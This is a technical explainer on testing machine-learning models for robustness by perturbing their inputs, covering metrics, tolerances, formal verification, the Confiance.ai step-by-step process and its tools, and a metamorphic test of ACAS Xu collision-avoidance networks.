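# Testing the robustness of machine-learning models by perturbing their inputs

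## What robustness testing by perturbation measures

Robustness testing by perturbation measures how well a machine-learning model works on imperfect input. Engineers take data on which they already know the model's behaviour, change the data in a defined way, run the model again and compare the results. They do this with models that process photographs, sensor signals, tables or text, especially where a wrong answer is expensive or dangerous.

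A toll station might use a camera to photograph each passing vehicle and a program to label it "car" or "truck". The program is an image classifier built around a model, a mathematical function whose numerical parameters training has fitted to many example photographs. For a sharp photograph of a car, the model returns "car". When an engineer blurs the photograph in software, much as a shaking camera mount would, the model returns "truck". The blur is a perturbation, a defined change to an input, and its strength is called its severity. Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and its severity is usually measured by the standard deviation of those weights, in pixels.

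Engineers need more than one photograph to judge a model, so they use a test set, a collection of photographs kept out of training and labelled with the correct answers. They run the model on the clean test set and score its outputs with a metric such as accuracy, the share of answers that match the labels. Together, the outputs and score are the model's nominal behaviour. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) explains how to test robustness in a technical report on neural networks, the kind of model behind most image classifiers. Evaluators apply the same metric first to a reference test set and then to data that represent the changed circumstances, and they deem the system robust if performance falls by a sufficiently small amount.

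### Performance drop and stability

Such a comparison gives two basic measurements. Here f is the model, M is the metric, x is a clean input and x′ is its perturbed version.

performance drop = M(f on clean data) − M(f on perturbed data)

stability = (number of inputs for which f(x′) = f(x)) ÷ (number of inputs)

Only the first formula uses labels. An engineer can compute stability from just the model's answers before and after the change. Six invented photographs are enough to show that the two measurements can differ.

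| True label | Model A, clean | Model A, blurred | Model B, clean | Model B, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | car | car | car | car |
| car | truck | truck | car | truck |
| truck | truck | truck | car | truck |
| truck | car | car | truck | car |
| truck | truck | truck | car | truck |
| car | truck | truck | car | car |

Model A gives each photograph the same answer before and after the blur, so its stability is 100% and its performance drop is zero. But it is wrong on three of the six photographs, which is no better than chance. Model B is right on four of the six in both conditions, so its performance drop is also zero. Yet four of its answers changed, so its stability is 33%. These changes don't show in its accuracy because two correct answers became wrong and two wrong ones became correct.

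Let a be the share of inputs that go from right to wrong under the perturbation, b the share that go from wrong to right, and c the share that go from one wrong answer to another. With accuracy as the metric, the drop is a − b, while stability is 1 − (a + b + c). The drop can therefore never exceed 1 minus the stability. This means high stability rules out a large drop, but stability can be low even when the drop is small. ISO describes the same relation in its 2021 report, stating that a robust system can be unstable and a stable one can fail to be robust, but that stability is still a strong indicator of robustness because it makes the outcome more predictable.

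Some authors prefer a ratio to a difference. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, give a robustness score that divides accuracy on the perturbed data by accuracy on the clean data. A fall from 90% to 80% then scores 0.89 and a fall from 50% to 40% scores 0.80, though both are drops of ten points. Model A would get a perfect 1 here too, so the nominal accuracy should be reported with either measure.

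When a model outputs a number, such as the remaining life of a bearing in hours, almost any noise changes the last decimal, so the tester counts the output as unchanged if it moves by less than a stated margin. ISO (2025), in a draft standard on statistical methods, covers this case under "sensitivity" and reserves "stability" for outputs that do not change at all.

### Tolerance, severity and the conditions of use

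Some loss of performance is usually acceptable. The tolerance is the largest departure from nominal behaviour that the requirement allows at a given severity of perturbation. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe the method of Confiance.ai, a French industrial research programme, in which the requirement must state this tolerance before testing can begin. How large it should be depends on the use. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that a model that supports clinical decisions warrants a much lower tolerance than a spam filter. ISO's draft adds that the organisation must set the threshold before the assessment, which removes the temptation to choose one the model has already met.

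A test at one severity gives one point. If engineers repeat it at several severities and plot the results, they get a robustness curve. Here are invented accuracies for two further toll-station models:

| Blur, in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 94% | 93% | 90% | 78% | 55% |
| Model D | 91% | 90% | 89% | 87% | 84% |

With a tolerance of five points, Model C passes at a blur of 2 but fails badly at 3. Model D starts with lower accuracy but still passes at 3. An engineer who tested only at 2 would prefer Model C, which is one point more accurate there, and would not know that its accuracy drops steeply by 3. Even with a curve, accuracy between the tested points is a guess, and at some severity the label becomes doubtful because a person could no longer tell the car from the truck.

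Which part of the curve matters depends on where the system will work. Engineers call the stated conditions of intended use the operational design domain (ODD). For the toll station, it might comprise daylight and floodlight, rain up to a certain intensity, speeds up to 60 km/h and a camera of a given type. The ISO (2023) standard on formal methods uses "domain" for a closely related idea, the set of possible inputs as described by attributes of the environment. In one of its examples, a system that captures faces needs them to measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible. Testers can turn such attributes into perturbations. If the speed limit and the shutter time together imply at most two pixels of blur, Model C's collapse at four pixels does not breach the requirement, unless vehicles regularly pass faster than the engineers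 assumed.

The claim "the classifier is robust to blur" is incomplete because it leaves out the severity, the metric and the tolerance. With a suitable choice of those three, almost any model would satisfy it. ISO's 2021 report criticises a similar goal, which requires only that a network cope with inputs unlike its training data. A network could meet that goal fully or not at all, depending on the inputs. ISO's improved version restricts the inputs to the same domain and refers to a list of metrics, but it still gives no severity or tolerance, although the report elsewhere defines a robustness property by thresholds that must hold on some testing data. A usable claim for Model C would be that Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to two pixels, at the settings tested, lowers its accuracy by at most five percentage points on a named test set. The claim should name the test set because,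 as the report also notes, the evaluation can come out differently on different data.

### Typical, worst and rare disturbances

Even a complete claim can mean different things depending on how the engineer picks the perturbations. There is little to pick with blur of a fixed strength but a great deal with random noise, because countless noise patterns have the same severity and some do more harm than others.

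Suppose that on every photograph one noise pattern in 100,000 changes the model's answer. To measure the effect of a typical disturbance, one engineer adds a random pattern to each of 2,000 photographs. The chance of seeing even one changed answer is about 2%, so the measured stability will very probably be 100%. To measure the effect of the worst disturbance, a second engineer searches each photograph for a pattern that makes the model fail. If the search is good enough, it succeeds on every photograph, and the worst-case stability is zero. A third engineer estimates the probability of failure with a method suited to rare events and gets 0.00001. The three results are consistent because they measure different properties of the same model under the same limit on the noise.

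The choice of measure should depend on what could go wrong at the toll station. Ordinary sensor noise is not aimed at the model's weak spots, so the typical effect is the natural measure for it. Perturbations that imitate a natural fault like this, and were not chosen to fool the model, are called corruptions. A driver who wants to pay the lower toll might search for weak spots, and then the test should use adversarial perturbations, which are found by deliberate search. The probability of failure matters most where a system makes so many decisions that rare errors occur regularly. With one failure per 100,000 vehicles and a million vehicles a month, the station would misclassify about ten vehicles a month. ISO's draft requires separate thresholds for a performance drop, the percentage of test cases that fail and the probability of a violation, so a result of one kind cannot satisfy a requirement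 of another. The draft also describes two methods, based on the separability of the data and the curvature of the output, but it sets no pass mark for them and recommends them only for comparing models.

### Inside and outside the intended domain

A failure also means something different if the input lay outside the conditions the system was designed for. ISO's draft illustrates this with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions within that use, such as distant background voices, a poor microphone, a corrupted audio file, or rare words like English technical terms that have become part of German. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs such as Austrian German, which has different words and pronunciation. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers shows users what would happen if they used it in Austria, although it is still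 not intended for use there.

An in-domain failure beyond the tolerance means the model does not meet a requirement. An out-of-distribution failure more often leads to a warning in the manual, or to a detector that flags such inputs and hands control to an operator.

ISO's draft also counts a change in proportions as out-of-distribution. If a recogniser was validated on equal numbers of men and women and then serves a group that is 80% male, its measured performance may change even though every speaker belongs to the intended domain. Ben Braiek and Khomh instead call data "shifted" when inputs vary strongly within the same domain, and reserve "out-of-distribution" for domains that differ fundamentally. Two test reports can therefore use the same term for different kinds of data, so the description of the data is a safer guide than the term.

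### Empirical and formal robustness

All the measurements so far concern empirical robustness, which is measured on a finite set of perturbed inputs. Formal robustness is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", where X is the region and ψ the required property of the output. In an example from ISO's 2023 standard, a network correctly labels a photograph "car" and must give the same label to every rotation of it within 5 degrees. A proof covers all those angles, including the ones a test would skip. Tests miss far more when the perturbation is pixel noise. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels may move by at most two steps, there are up to 5^3072 possible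 pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits, so a million passed tests leave practically all of them untried. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore rejects the inference from "the attack found nothing" to "the model is robust", since a failed search does not prove robustness for all inputs. The obstacle to proof is the computation it requires. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verification is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Complete verifiers, which settle every case if they have enough time, can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they compute guaranteed outer bounds on the output, but when those bounds are too loose the result is "unknown".

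Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Their benchmarks include aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs, and an image classifier with 138 million parameters for which some tasks perturb only a single pixel. The team that proposed the benchmark for transformers, a more complicated architecture, cut the networks down to two or three layers because the originals are so hard to verify. A small network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, correctly classified 83.54% of the unaltered pictures. When each colour value could change by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, a leading verifier could certify the correct answer for 66.04% of 10,000 test pictures, and it reached its 1,000-second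 time limit on 6.58%. Each proof covers only small changes to one picture, so applying the 66.04% figure to new pictures takes the same statistical reasoning as any other test result.

A proof also concerns the mathematical network, whereas the deployed one runs on a computer that rounds its numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of these rounded operations and use them to mislead every verifier tested. They designed the networks for this purpose, so the result shows that a proof can fail to hold for the deployed network, but not how often this happens by accident. Tools that analyse the program code itself, including rounding, handle much smaller models. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts their upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons.

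Awadid and Robert add that formal verification in industry requires a tool compatible with the model, a manageable number of input dimensions, and an existing formal specification. They regard formal and empirical evaluation as complementary, but they set out the empirical process in detail because formal evaluation often fails to meet one of these conditions.

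## The Confiance.ai process, step by step

Confiance.ai was a French research programme that developed methods for building machine learning into critical systems, whose failure can cost lives or do other unacceptable harm. It began in 2021 with funding from France 2030, a state investment plan. Its thirteen founding members included Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales as well as public research institutes, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), a press release from one of those institutes. *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), a white paper directed by Michel Morvan, counts more than 50 partners over four years. They spent the first year surveying the research and existing tools, then studied industrial use cases and wrote guidelines for designing, integrating and evaluating machine-learning components.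 They did not study generative AI.

Awadid, Robert and Langlois (2024), in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, thought such guidelines necessary because engineers of conventional software can follow established standards and company procedures, but nobody had written a detailed step-by-step guide for critical systems that contain machine learning. Awadid and Robert supplied one for robustness testing in a 2024 symposium paper, published in 2025. They criticise earlier approaches as purely technical, because only specialists in machine-learning algorithms can apply them, and they want system engineers and data engineers to be able to follow theirs too. Machine-learning specialists, system engineers and data engineers drew up the process together as diagrams in Capella, a modelling tool the team already knew.

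### Where the test sits in development

Engineers often draw the development of a conventional system as a V. They break the system's requirements into requirements for smaller and smaller parts down the left side, then test the parts and the assembled system against those requirements up the right side. Awadid and Robert extend the V to a W for the machine-learning part, in line with ISO/IEC 5338, a 2023 international standard on the life cycle of AI systems. Thales's *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026) describes the two halves. In the first V, engineers specify, train and verify the model on development computers, such as a private cluster. In the second, they turn it into software or electronics for the machine that will run it, such as a vehicle's onboard computer.

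The robustness test belongs to the first V, after training and before implementation. In the programme's diagrams, "evaluate the trained model" includes "evaluate its robustness", which in turn includes the test by sampling and perturbation. Awadid and colleagues recommend doing this test first and attempting formal verification only once the results are satisfactory, because proofs require a lot of resources. Testing first also makes sense because a single perturbed photograph that violates the required property shows that the property does not hold throughout the region, and a proof is then impossible.

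Early testing spares engineers the work of implementing a model that would have failed. But the result then applies to the model as it runs on the development computers, and the program on the target machine may round numbers differently or contain a coding mistake. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, therefore want engineers to demonstrate that results obtained before implementation still hold after it. Thales proposes to rerun the design-stage test data on the target machine, along with extra cases for response time, memory and power consumption. A robustness result carries over only if those data include the perturbed photographs, so the engineer should keep the image files, or at least the exact settings and random seeds that produced them.

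### The requirement

The ML algorithm engineer, the specialist who designs and trains the model, carries out the test. The test cannot start without a requirement that states the tolerance at a given severity. With f for the model and M for the metric as before, T for the test set, P for the perturbation, s for its severity and τ for the tolerance, a requirement on the performance drop has this form:

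M(f on T) − M(f on T perturbed by P at severity s) ≤ τ

For the toll station, it might read: "When we add Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.0 pixels to the 2,000 test photographs, accuracy falls by at most 3.0 percentage points."

Mattioli and colleagues derive a model's requirements from those for the whole system and ask for numerical performance objectives, with tolerances where applicable. In this invented case, the 2.0 pixels could follow from the speed limit and the shutter time. The 3.0 points could follow from how many errors the billing office can correct. If its clerks can correct at most 7% of the records, and a prototype mislabels 4% of the clean photographs, blur can add at most three percentage points. Mattioli and colleagues also ask engineers to document why each derived requirement exists and to pass it on to the people who assess the system's safety. Those people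 can then check whether the clerks can correct 7% of the records.

A limit on the drop alone could still leave the clerks with too many records to correct. A model that falls from 94.0% to 91.5% under blur passes with a drop of 2.5 points, but it leaves 8.5% of the records to correct, which is more than the clerks can manage. A model that falls from 98.0% to 94.5% fails with a drop of 3.5 points, although it leaves only 5.5%. The requirement should therefore include a minimum accuracy under blur, here 93%, either alongside the tolerance or in place of it.

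An average over all photographs can also hide a failure in one class. A tolerance of three percentage points on 2,000 photographs allows 60 more errors. If only 100 of the photographs show trucks, all 60 of those errors could be on trucks and the model would still pass. A toll company that charges more for trucks would want a separate tolerance for them.

The wording "at a given severity" is also ambiguous. Awadid and Robert express the requirement for "a certain intensity" of perturbation, which an engineer can read as exactly 2.0 pixels or as everything up to 2.0. Most models will give the same result under both readings, because more blur usually does more harm. But a model trained on photographs blurred by exactly 2.0 pixels may do better at 2.0 than at 1.0, so it could meet the requirement under the first reading and fail it under the second. A larger rotation can also do less harm than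 a smaller one. A picture of a playing card is harder to recognise after a quarter turn than after a half turn, which leaves it looking almost the same. If the ODD includes every severity up to the maximum, the requirement should say "up to", and the engineer should test several levels.

### From the inputs to a measured difference

In the first activity, the engineer identifies the type of problem, data and perturbation. For the toll station, these are image classification, photographs and Gaussian blur. The engineer also needs the trained model, the labelled test set and the requirement. The result is a description of the test that is complete enough for the engineer to choose a tool.

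In the second activity, the engineer uses the description to select the most suitable tool from the programme's own collection. The tools differ in the data and models they support. The selected tool will both perturb the data and run the test.

In the third activity, the tool applies the perturbation to the test set. It makes a blurred copy of each of the 2,000 clean photographs and keeps the original label, because a blurred photograph of a car still shows a car. Two details of this step can change the result.

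The strength of the blur depends on whether the engineer adds it to the original photograph or to a smaller version. Many image classifiers shrink a photograph before the model processes it. If the program shrinks it to a quarter of its width and height, a blur of 2.0 pixels on the original amounts to only about 0.5 pixels in the small version. Adding 2.0 pixels of blur to the small version therefore tests a disturbance four times as strong. A shaking camera blurs the photograph before any software processes it, so the engineer should blur the original. Awadid and Robert allow for such resizing software in their name for the parent activity, which covers the trained model and, if necessary, its "complementary software elements".

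The requirement should also specify whether 2.0 pixels means the added blur, as it does here, or the total, because no camera is perfectly sharp and the photographs already have some blur. Successive Gaussian blurs combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if the clean photographs have a blur of 1.0 pixel, adding 2.0 gives √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 pixels in total.

The fourth activity is to run the model on the perturbed test set and calculate the performance indicators fixed in advance. The output is the model's answers and their score. In the example, the model correctly labels 1,848 of the 2,000 blurred photographs, or 92.4%.

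In the fifth activity, the engineer compares this score with the nominal behaviour. The model was right on 1,920 of the clean photographs, or 96.0%. The drop is 3.6 points, or 72 photographs, which exceeds the tolerance of 60.

Awadid and Robert do not say exactly which quantities to compare. They mention measuring performance, but also comparing the model's response with its nominal behaviour, which could mean measuring stability. At 2.0 pixels the model would fail on either measure if the requirement allowed 3% of the answers, or 60, to change, because the number of correct answers fell by 72, so at least 72 answers changed.

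### The decision

In the sixth activity, the engineer decides whether the model satisfies the requirement. Awadid and Robert distinguish three cases. If the difference is no larger than the tolerance, the engineer reports that it does. If the difference is significantly larger, the engineer reports the failure and stops, because Awadid and Robert do not consider further evaluation worthwhile. If the difference is only slightly larger, the engineer can lower the severity, perturb the clean test set again and repeat the measurement until the difference falls below the tolerance.

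The toll-station model exceeded its tolerance by 0.6 points. Suppose that the engineer regards this as slight and tries a blur of 1.5 pixels next:

| Blur, in pixels | Correct, of 2,000 | Accuracy | Drop, in points | Within 3.0 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,920 | 96.0% | – | – |
| 1.5 | 1,870 | 93.5% | 2.5 | yes |
| 2.0 | 1,848 | 92.4% | 3.6 | no |

The model is now within the tolerance, and the engineer can move on to the last activity, the report. Awadid and Robert state the verdict for the first case, but they do not say what the engineer should conclude after lowering the severity. The requirement was set at 2.0 pixels, so the model still fails it despite the result at 1.5. The report should therefore give the failure first. It could read: "The model does not meet the requirement. With 2.0 pixels of added blur, its accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and the requirement allows 3.0.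 With 1.5 pixels, it fell by 2.5 points on the same test set."

The second measurement is still useful because it helps the company decide what to do. The company could retrain the model, or change the system so that strong blur no longer occurs. If blur grows in proportion to exposure time, cutting the exposure time by a quarter would reduce the blur from 2.0 pixels to 1.5. The photographs would also be darker, so the engineer would have to test the model on darker photographs too. Alternatively, the company could accept a weaker requirement, but then the system engineers would have to show that the station would still work acceptably.

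Retraining also makes the next test less reliable if it reuses the same test data. Mattioli and colleagues recommend separate data for training, tuning and testing, so that information about the test data does not leak into the model. If developers retrain the model five times and check it against the same 2,000 blurred photographs each time, they end up choosing the version that suits those photographs best, which may be partly why it passes. The process contains no safeguard against this, but developers could simply use a fresh test set for the final check.

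Awadid and Robert also offer an alternative to stopping at the first severity that passes. The engineer keeps lowering the severity towards zero, whatever the tolerance, to get a fuller picture of the range in which the model is robust. The result is the robustness curve described earlier, measured downwards from the required severity. It would reveal a model that passes at 1.5 pixels, where its developers happened to train it, but fails again at 1.0.

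The engineer can also use the low end of the curve to check the tool. As the blur approaches zero, accuracy should return to 96.0%. If it settled at 95.0% instead, blur could not be the cause of the missing point, and the engineer would have to look for something else the tool does to the photographs, such as saving them at a lower quality. Every drop measured so far might then be partly due to that other change.

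### Problems with the decision rule

Awadid and Robert don't define "slightly" or "significantly". The toll-station model exceeds its tolerance by 0.6 points, which sounds small, but that is 20% of the tolerance, which sounds larger. One engineer would go on to test 1.5 pixels and another would stop. Both would have to report the failure at 2.0 pixels, but only the first engineer's report would help the company decide about the shutter. The programme intended the process for system engineers, data engineers and ML algorithm engineers, who may well disagree about what counts as slight.

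The requirement could settle this by fixing a number in advance, for example that the engineer continues whenever the drop is less than twice the tolerance. It may be simpler to measure the whole curve every time. A model that takes a hundredth of a second per photograph processes 2,000 in 20 seconds, so twenty severities take less than seven minutes, and the labels cost nothing extra. Stopping early is worthwhile only when each run is slow or expensive, for instance because it needs a simulator or rented computers. Developers arguably need the whole curve most when a model fails badly, because they have to find out at what severity the failures begin.

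The process also leaves the step size open, and this choice affects the result. The engineer went from 2.0 directly to 1.5 and would report 1.5 as the highest level that passed. Linear interpolation between the two measured drops gives a drop of 3.0 points at a blur of about 1.7 pixels, so steps of 0.1 might have led the engineer to report 1.7 for the same model. Halving the interval is more efficient than using small steps. If the drop grows steadily with the blur, a test at 1.75 would narrow the limit to within a quarter of a pixel, and one more test would narrow it to an eighth.

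At the lower severity, whether the model passes could depend on whether the engineer measures performance drop or stability. With a blur of 1.5 pixels, the model classifies 50 fewer photographs correctly. If the blur corrects b wrong answers, it must also make 50 + b correct answers wrong, so 50 + 2b answers change. If at most 60 answers may change, the model fails once the blur corrects six of its original mistakes. An engineer who compares accuracies would still pass it.

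The rule also treats the measured accuracies as exact, although the 2,000 photographs are only a sample of the traffic. The model missed the tolerance by 12 photographs at 2.0 pixels and met it by 10 at 1.5, so a different sample could have changed either result. Repeating the test at lower severities also makes a pass by chance more likely. Thales recommends that engineers specify confidence scores along with the metrics to deal with this uncertainty, but Awadid and Robert's decision rule does not include them.

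The rule only lowers the severity, so the evaluation ends when a model passes, without showing how close the model came to failing. A model that loses 2.9 points at 2.0 pixels gets the same verdict as one that loses 0.2. A few measurements above the required level would reveal a collapse like Model C's, which matters if some drivers exceed the speed limit.

Finally, Awadid and Robert follow one type of perturbation through the steps. A photograph of a vehicle passing at dusk in the rain may be dark, streaked and blurred at once. A model that loses two points to each disturbance separately could lose six points, or many more, when all three occur together. The engineer can treat a combination as a separate perturbation, but only if the requirement includes that combination.

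These gaps don't undermine the basic procedure, which requires a company to choose the perturbation, the severity and the tolerance before anyone looks at a result. An engineer can close most of the gaps by adding a few sentences to the requirement.

### Evidence from industry

It is harder to judge whether the process works well in practice. Awadid and Robert report that the programme evaluated it on industrial cases, including weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in factories, but the details are confidential. They call the experience highly valuable because feedback from industry led to improvements in some of the tools. This is evidence that engineers could use the tools and give feedback on them. It doesn't show whether two teams would reach the same verdict on the same model, or whether a drop in performance measured on artificially blurred photographs predicts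 the drop that a real shaking camera causes.

Other publications by the partners do not settle those questions either. In early 2024, Awadid and colleagues wrote that the partners had tried each method on its own use case but had not yet evaluated several in sequence on the same one. In a press release that March, IRT SystemX reported that Renault's weld inspection had provided the first end-to-end evaluation. Renault already knew that an automatic inspection system was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where an operator checked the welds, especially the critical ones. IRT SystemX described the methods as "perfectly applicable" to this case but gave no measurements. It did report that Air Liquide's program for counting gas bottles reached a precision above 98% in bad weather, after engineers added a step that removed raindrops and snowflakes from the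 pictures. That figure reflects the benefit of cleaning up the input, and an outsider can learn little from it about the quality of the robustness test.

The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) claims that the programme's methods and tools "have been applied and validated" on a dozen industrial use cases. The association has taken over those methods and tools and promotes their use. Its summary does not explain what counted as validation. Outsiders can examine more in the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, a public scheme for scoring weld-inspection models. One of its criteria is that a model's output stays the same when the input is blurred.

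The programme documents its methods in the Body of Knowledge, a website it opened to industry and researchers in March 2024. *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge* (Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues, 2024) describes how the partners compiled it from standards, research papers and expert knowledge, and had data scientists, software engineers and safety engineers review it. Such a review can catch a missing or impractical step, but it cannot replace results from tested models. Awadid and Robert planned to add their robustness process to the site, so a newer version may differ from the one in their paper. The European Trustworthy AI Association counts about 30 software releases in the year before its founding in September 2025, but does not say whether any changed the decision rule. An engineer who applies the process should therefore check the site for the current version and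 state in the test report which version was used.

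## The Confiance.ai tools and the test of 45 collision-avoidance networks

The second activity of the Confiance.ai process is choosing a tool. A suitable tool can save an engineer a lot of programming because it loads the trained model, makes perturbed copies of the test data at set severities, runs the model on every copy, and records and plots the results.

Loading a model can be complicated because models come in several file formats, and a tool may support only some of them. The engineer may also have to write an adapter, a short program that takes a photograph from the tool, runs it through the resizing software and the model, and returns the label.

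Tools also differ in how much access to the model they require. A tool that measures the effect of blur only has to send the model photographs and collect its answers, so an engineer can test a supplier's model as a black box, without its parameters. Many searches for adversarial perturbations also use gradients, which describe how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and a tool normally needs the parameters to calculate them.

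The tool should record every answer, not just a score for each severity. An engineer who has only a score, such as an accuracy of 92.4%, can't later calculate stability or check trucks separately.

### The programme's collection

Awadid and Robert describe six components that test robustness:

| Component | Data and models | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Attack Characterization | Neural networks | Adversarial perturbations of varying intensity |
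| AIMOS | Many types of model | Noise, blur, lost pixels, lines and columns |
| Amplification Method for Robustness Evaluation | Images and time series | Noise, blur, dead pixels, lines and columns |
| Non-overlapping Corruption Benchmarker | Neural networks for images | Imitations of natural corruptions at several severities |
| Time-series Robustness Characterizer | Time series | Noise keyed to frequency |
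| Chiru | Any model for which the user adds support | Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, among others |

The adversarial component builds on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library that originated at IBM. The component runs gradient-based searches such as projected gradient descent, DeepFool and NewtonFool, so it is poorly suited to black-box models. The toolbox also covers attacks that don't perturb the inputs to a trained model, such as tampering with the training data or copying a model by querying it many times.

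The amplification tool and the time-series characterizer both use Python scripts called "noise functions". In the simplest case, the script computes x′ = x + k·n, where n is a sample of noise and k sets the severity. An engineer who can record the real machine's noise can use the recording as n and raise k with each run.

The corruption benchmarker measures how much accuracy drops as the severity changes. Its designers chose corruptions that overlap as little as possible, so that several similar kinds of blur don't dominate the result. Chiru has a graphical interface for viewing results but no built-in support for any model format, so the user has to write an adapter.

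A seventh component tests watermarks. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's behaviour, such as unusual answers to a few secret inputs, which lets the owner prove that a copy is theirs. The component simulates attackers who try to remove the watermark, present a counterfeit one or avoid the check. These tests measure how well the owner can prove ownership. They don't measure how accurate the model is on perturbed inputs, since a thief could remove the watermark without changing any answer on the test set, and a model with a secure watermark could still mistake blurred cars for trucks.

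### Choosing a tool for a known fault

Awadid and Robert give a physical cause for each of AIMOS's image perturbations. Gaussian blur and motion blur imitate camera vibration, and defocus blur imitates a change in focus. Missing pixels, columns or lines imitate a failing sensor. They attribute Gaussian noise to electrical effects. They attribute Poisson noise to heat, and its strength depends on the pixel's brightness.

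An engineer should check these causes against the actual camera. For example, Poisson noise also comes from the random arrival of light particles, so a cold camera produces it too. Motion blur applied to a whole photograph imitates a moving camera, but when a fast vehicle passes a still camera, only the vehicle is blurred.

If the toll station's camera mast vibrates in the wind and its older cameras sometimes lose lines of pixels, AIMOS and the amplification tool would cover both faults, while Chiru's noise and blur would cover only the vibration. AIMOS would be better for comparing models of different types from several suppliers, since its developers designed it for that. The amplification tool would suit an engineer who wants to script another fault, such as ice on the lens. If the company is more worried about drivers who alter their vehicles to pay the lower toll, it needs the adversarial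 component.

For example, a time-series model might predict the remaining life of a bearing from a vibration sensor that also picks up the constant-frequency hum of a nearby pump. The time-series characterizer fits this case because its noise function depends on frequency. The engineer can measure the hum on site and use its strength to set the severity.

The same function would not help with a loose or broken sensor. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, list biased, missing and misaligned readings alongside noisy ones. *TS-Fault* (2026) rejects independent noise as a model of real faults, because faults follow patterns over time and can break the relationship between variables. If the bearing's temperature and vibration normally rise together, a thermometer stuck at 60 °C breaks that link even though 60 °C is a plausible reading.

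An engineer could write a noise function for such a fault or use a tool from outside the programme. For example, *TSRBench*, a package on PyPI, adds sustained shifts and sudden spikes to any time series in a CSV file. It scales them to the extremes of that series, so a signal that varies little gets smaller spikes than one that varies a lot. The engineer then runs the model on the corrupted files.

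### Which tools are public

The European Trustworthy AI Association has started to maintain the programme's 50 or so engineering tools and release them under open-source licences. In its 2026 profile on b2match, a networking site, it describes continuous updates. But the association doesn't name the released tools in its 2025 summary, so it is unclear whether they include, for example, Chiru or the corruption benchmarker. Before planning a test around a tool, an engineer should check whether it has been released, under which licence, and when the last release was.

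The evidence is better for two related tools. CAISAR, a platform that combines formal verification with metamorphic testing, is available under the open-source LGPLv2 licence, according to its developer, the French research institute CEA-List. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is also public, and a copy of GitHub's *trusted ai* topic page shows that it was updated on 12 December 2025. Neither fact guarantees that the programme's own adversarial component works with the latest version of the toolbox.

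### Testing without labels

CEA-List also developed AIMOS, short for AI Metamorphism Observing Software. It uses metamorphic testing, which needs no labels. The engineer states a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change, or not change, when the input changes in a known way:

f(t(x)) = g(f(x))

Here f is the model, t is the change to the input and g is the matching change to the output. For blur, g leaves the output unchanged, so the stability is the share of inputs that satisfy the relation. Other transformations change the correct answer. If a model draws a box around each vehicle and the engineer flips the photograph from left to right, each box should move to the other side.

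To test a relation, AIMOS runs the model on the original input and on the transformed one. It derives the expected second answer from the transformation and compares it with the actual one (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022, *CAISAR*). If the relation is valid and the two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, but if they agree, both could still be wrong.

### Mirrored encounters in the air

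Airbus provided a case in which the correct answer should change. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its neural networks receive the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and select one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The system switches between 45 networks, one for each combination of its previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are too close in altitude (nine possibilities).

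Suppose an aircraft approaches from the front left on a course that crosses the drone's path, and the network advises a weak right turn. In the mirrored encounter, the aircraft approaches from the front right, and the network should advise a weak left turn. If the original advisory is "clear of conflict", it should stay the same in the mirrored encounter.

CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* reports that 42 of the 45 networks were more than 95% stable in this test and the other three were 60% to 70% stable. "Stable" must mean that the second answer was the one expected under the relation, since a left turn should become a right turn.

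If the relation is valid, these figures also give a minimum error rate, though not a maximum. A network that is 65% stable gives conflicting answers in 35 of every 100 pairs. Each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 35 of the 200 answers (17.5%) are wrong. For a network that is 95% stable, the minimum is 2.5%.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues break down the results by "previous answer":

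| Previous answer | Identical answers, on average |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 89.7% |
| Weak left | 95.9% |
| Weak right | 99.6% |
| Strong left | 95.3% |
| Strong right | 99.8% |

The label probably refers to the previous advice that selects the network, in which case each row averages nine networks. If both publications report the same test, at least two of the three weak networks must then be in the first row, because one network at 60% and eight at 95% would average 91.1%, above the measured 89.7%. The system uses the first row's networks when it has not yet told the drone to turn, so their output determines the first turn.

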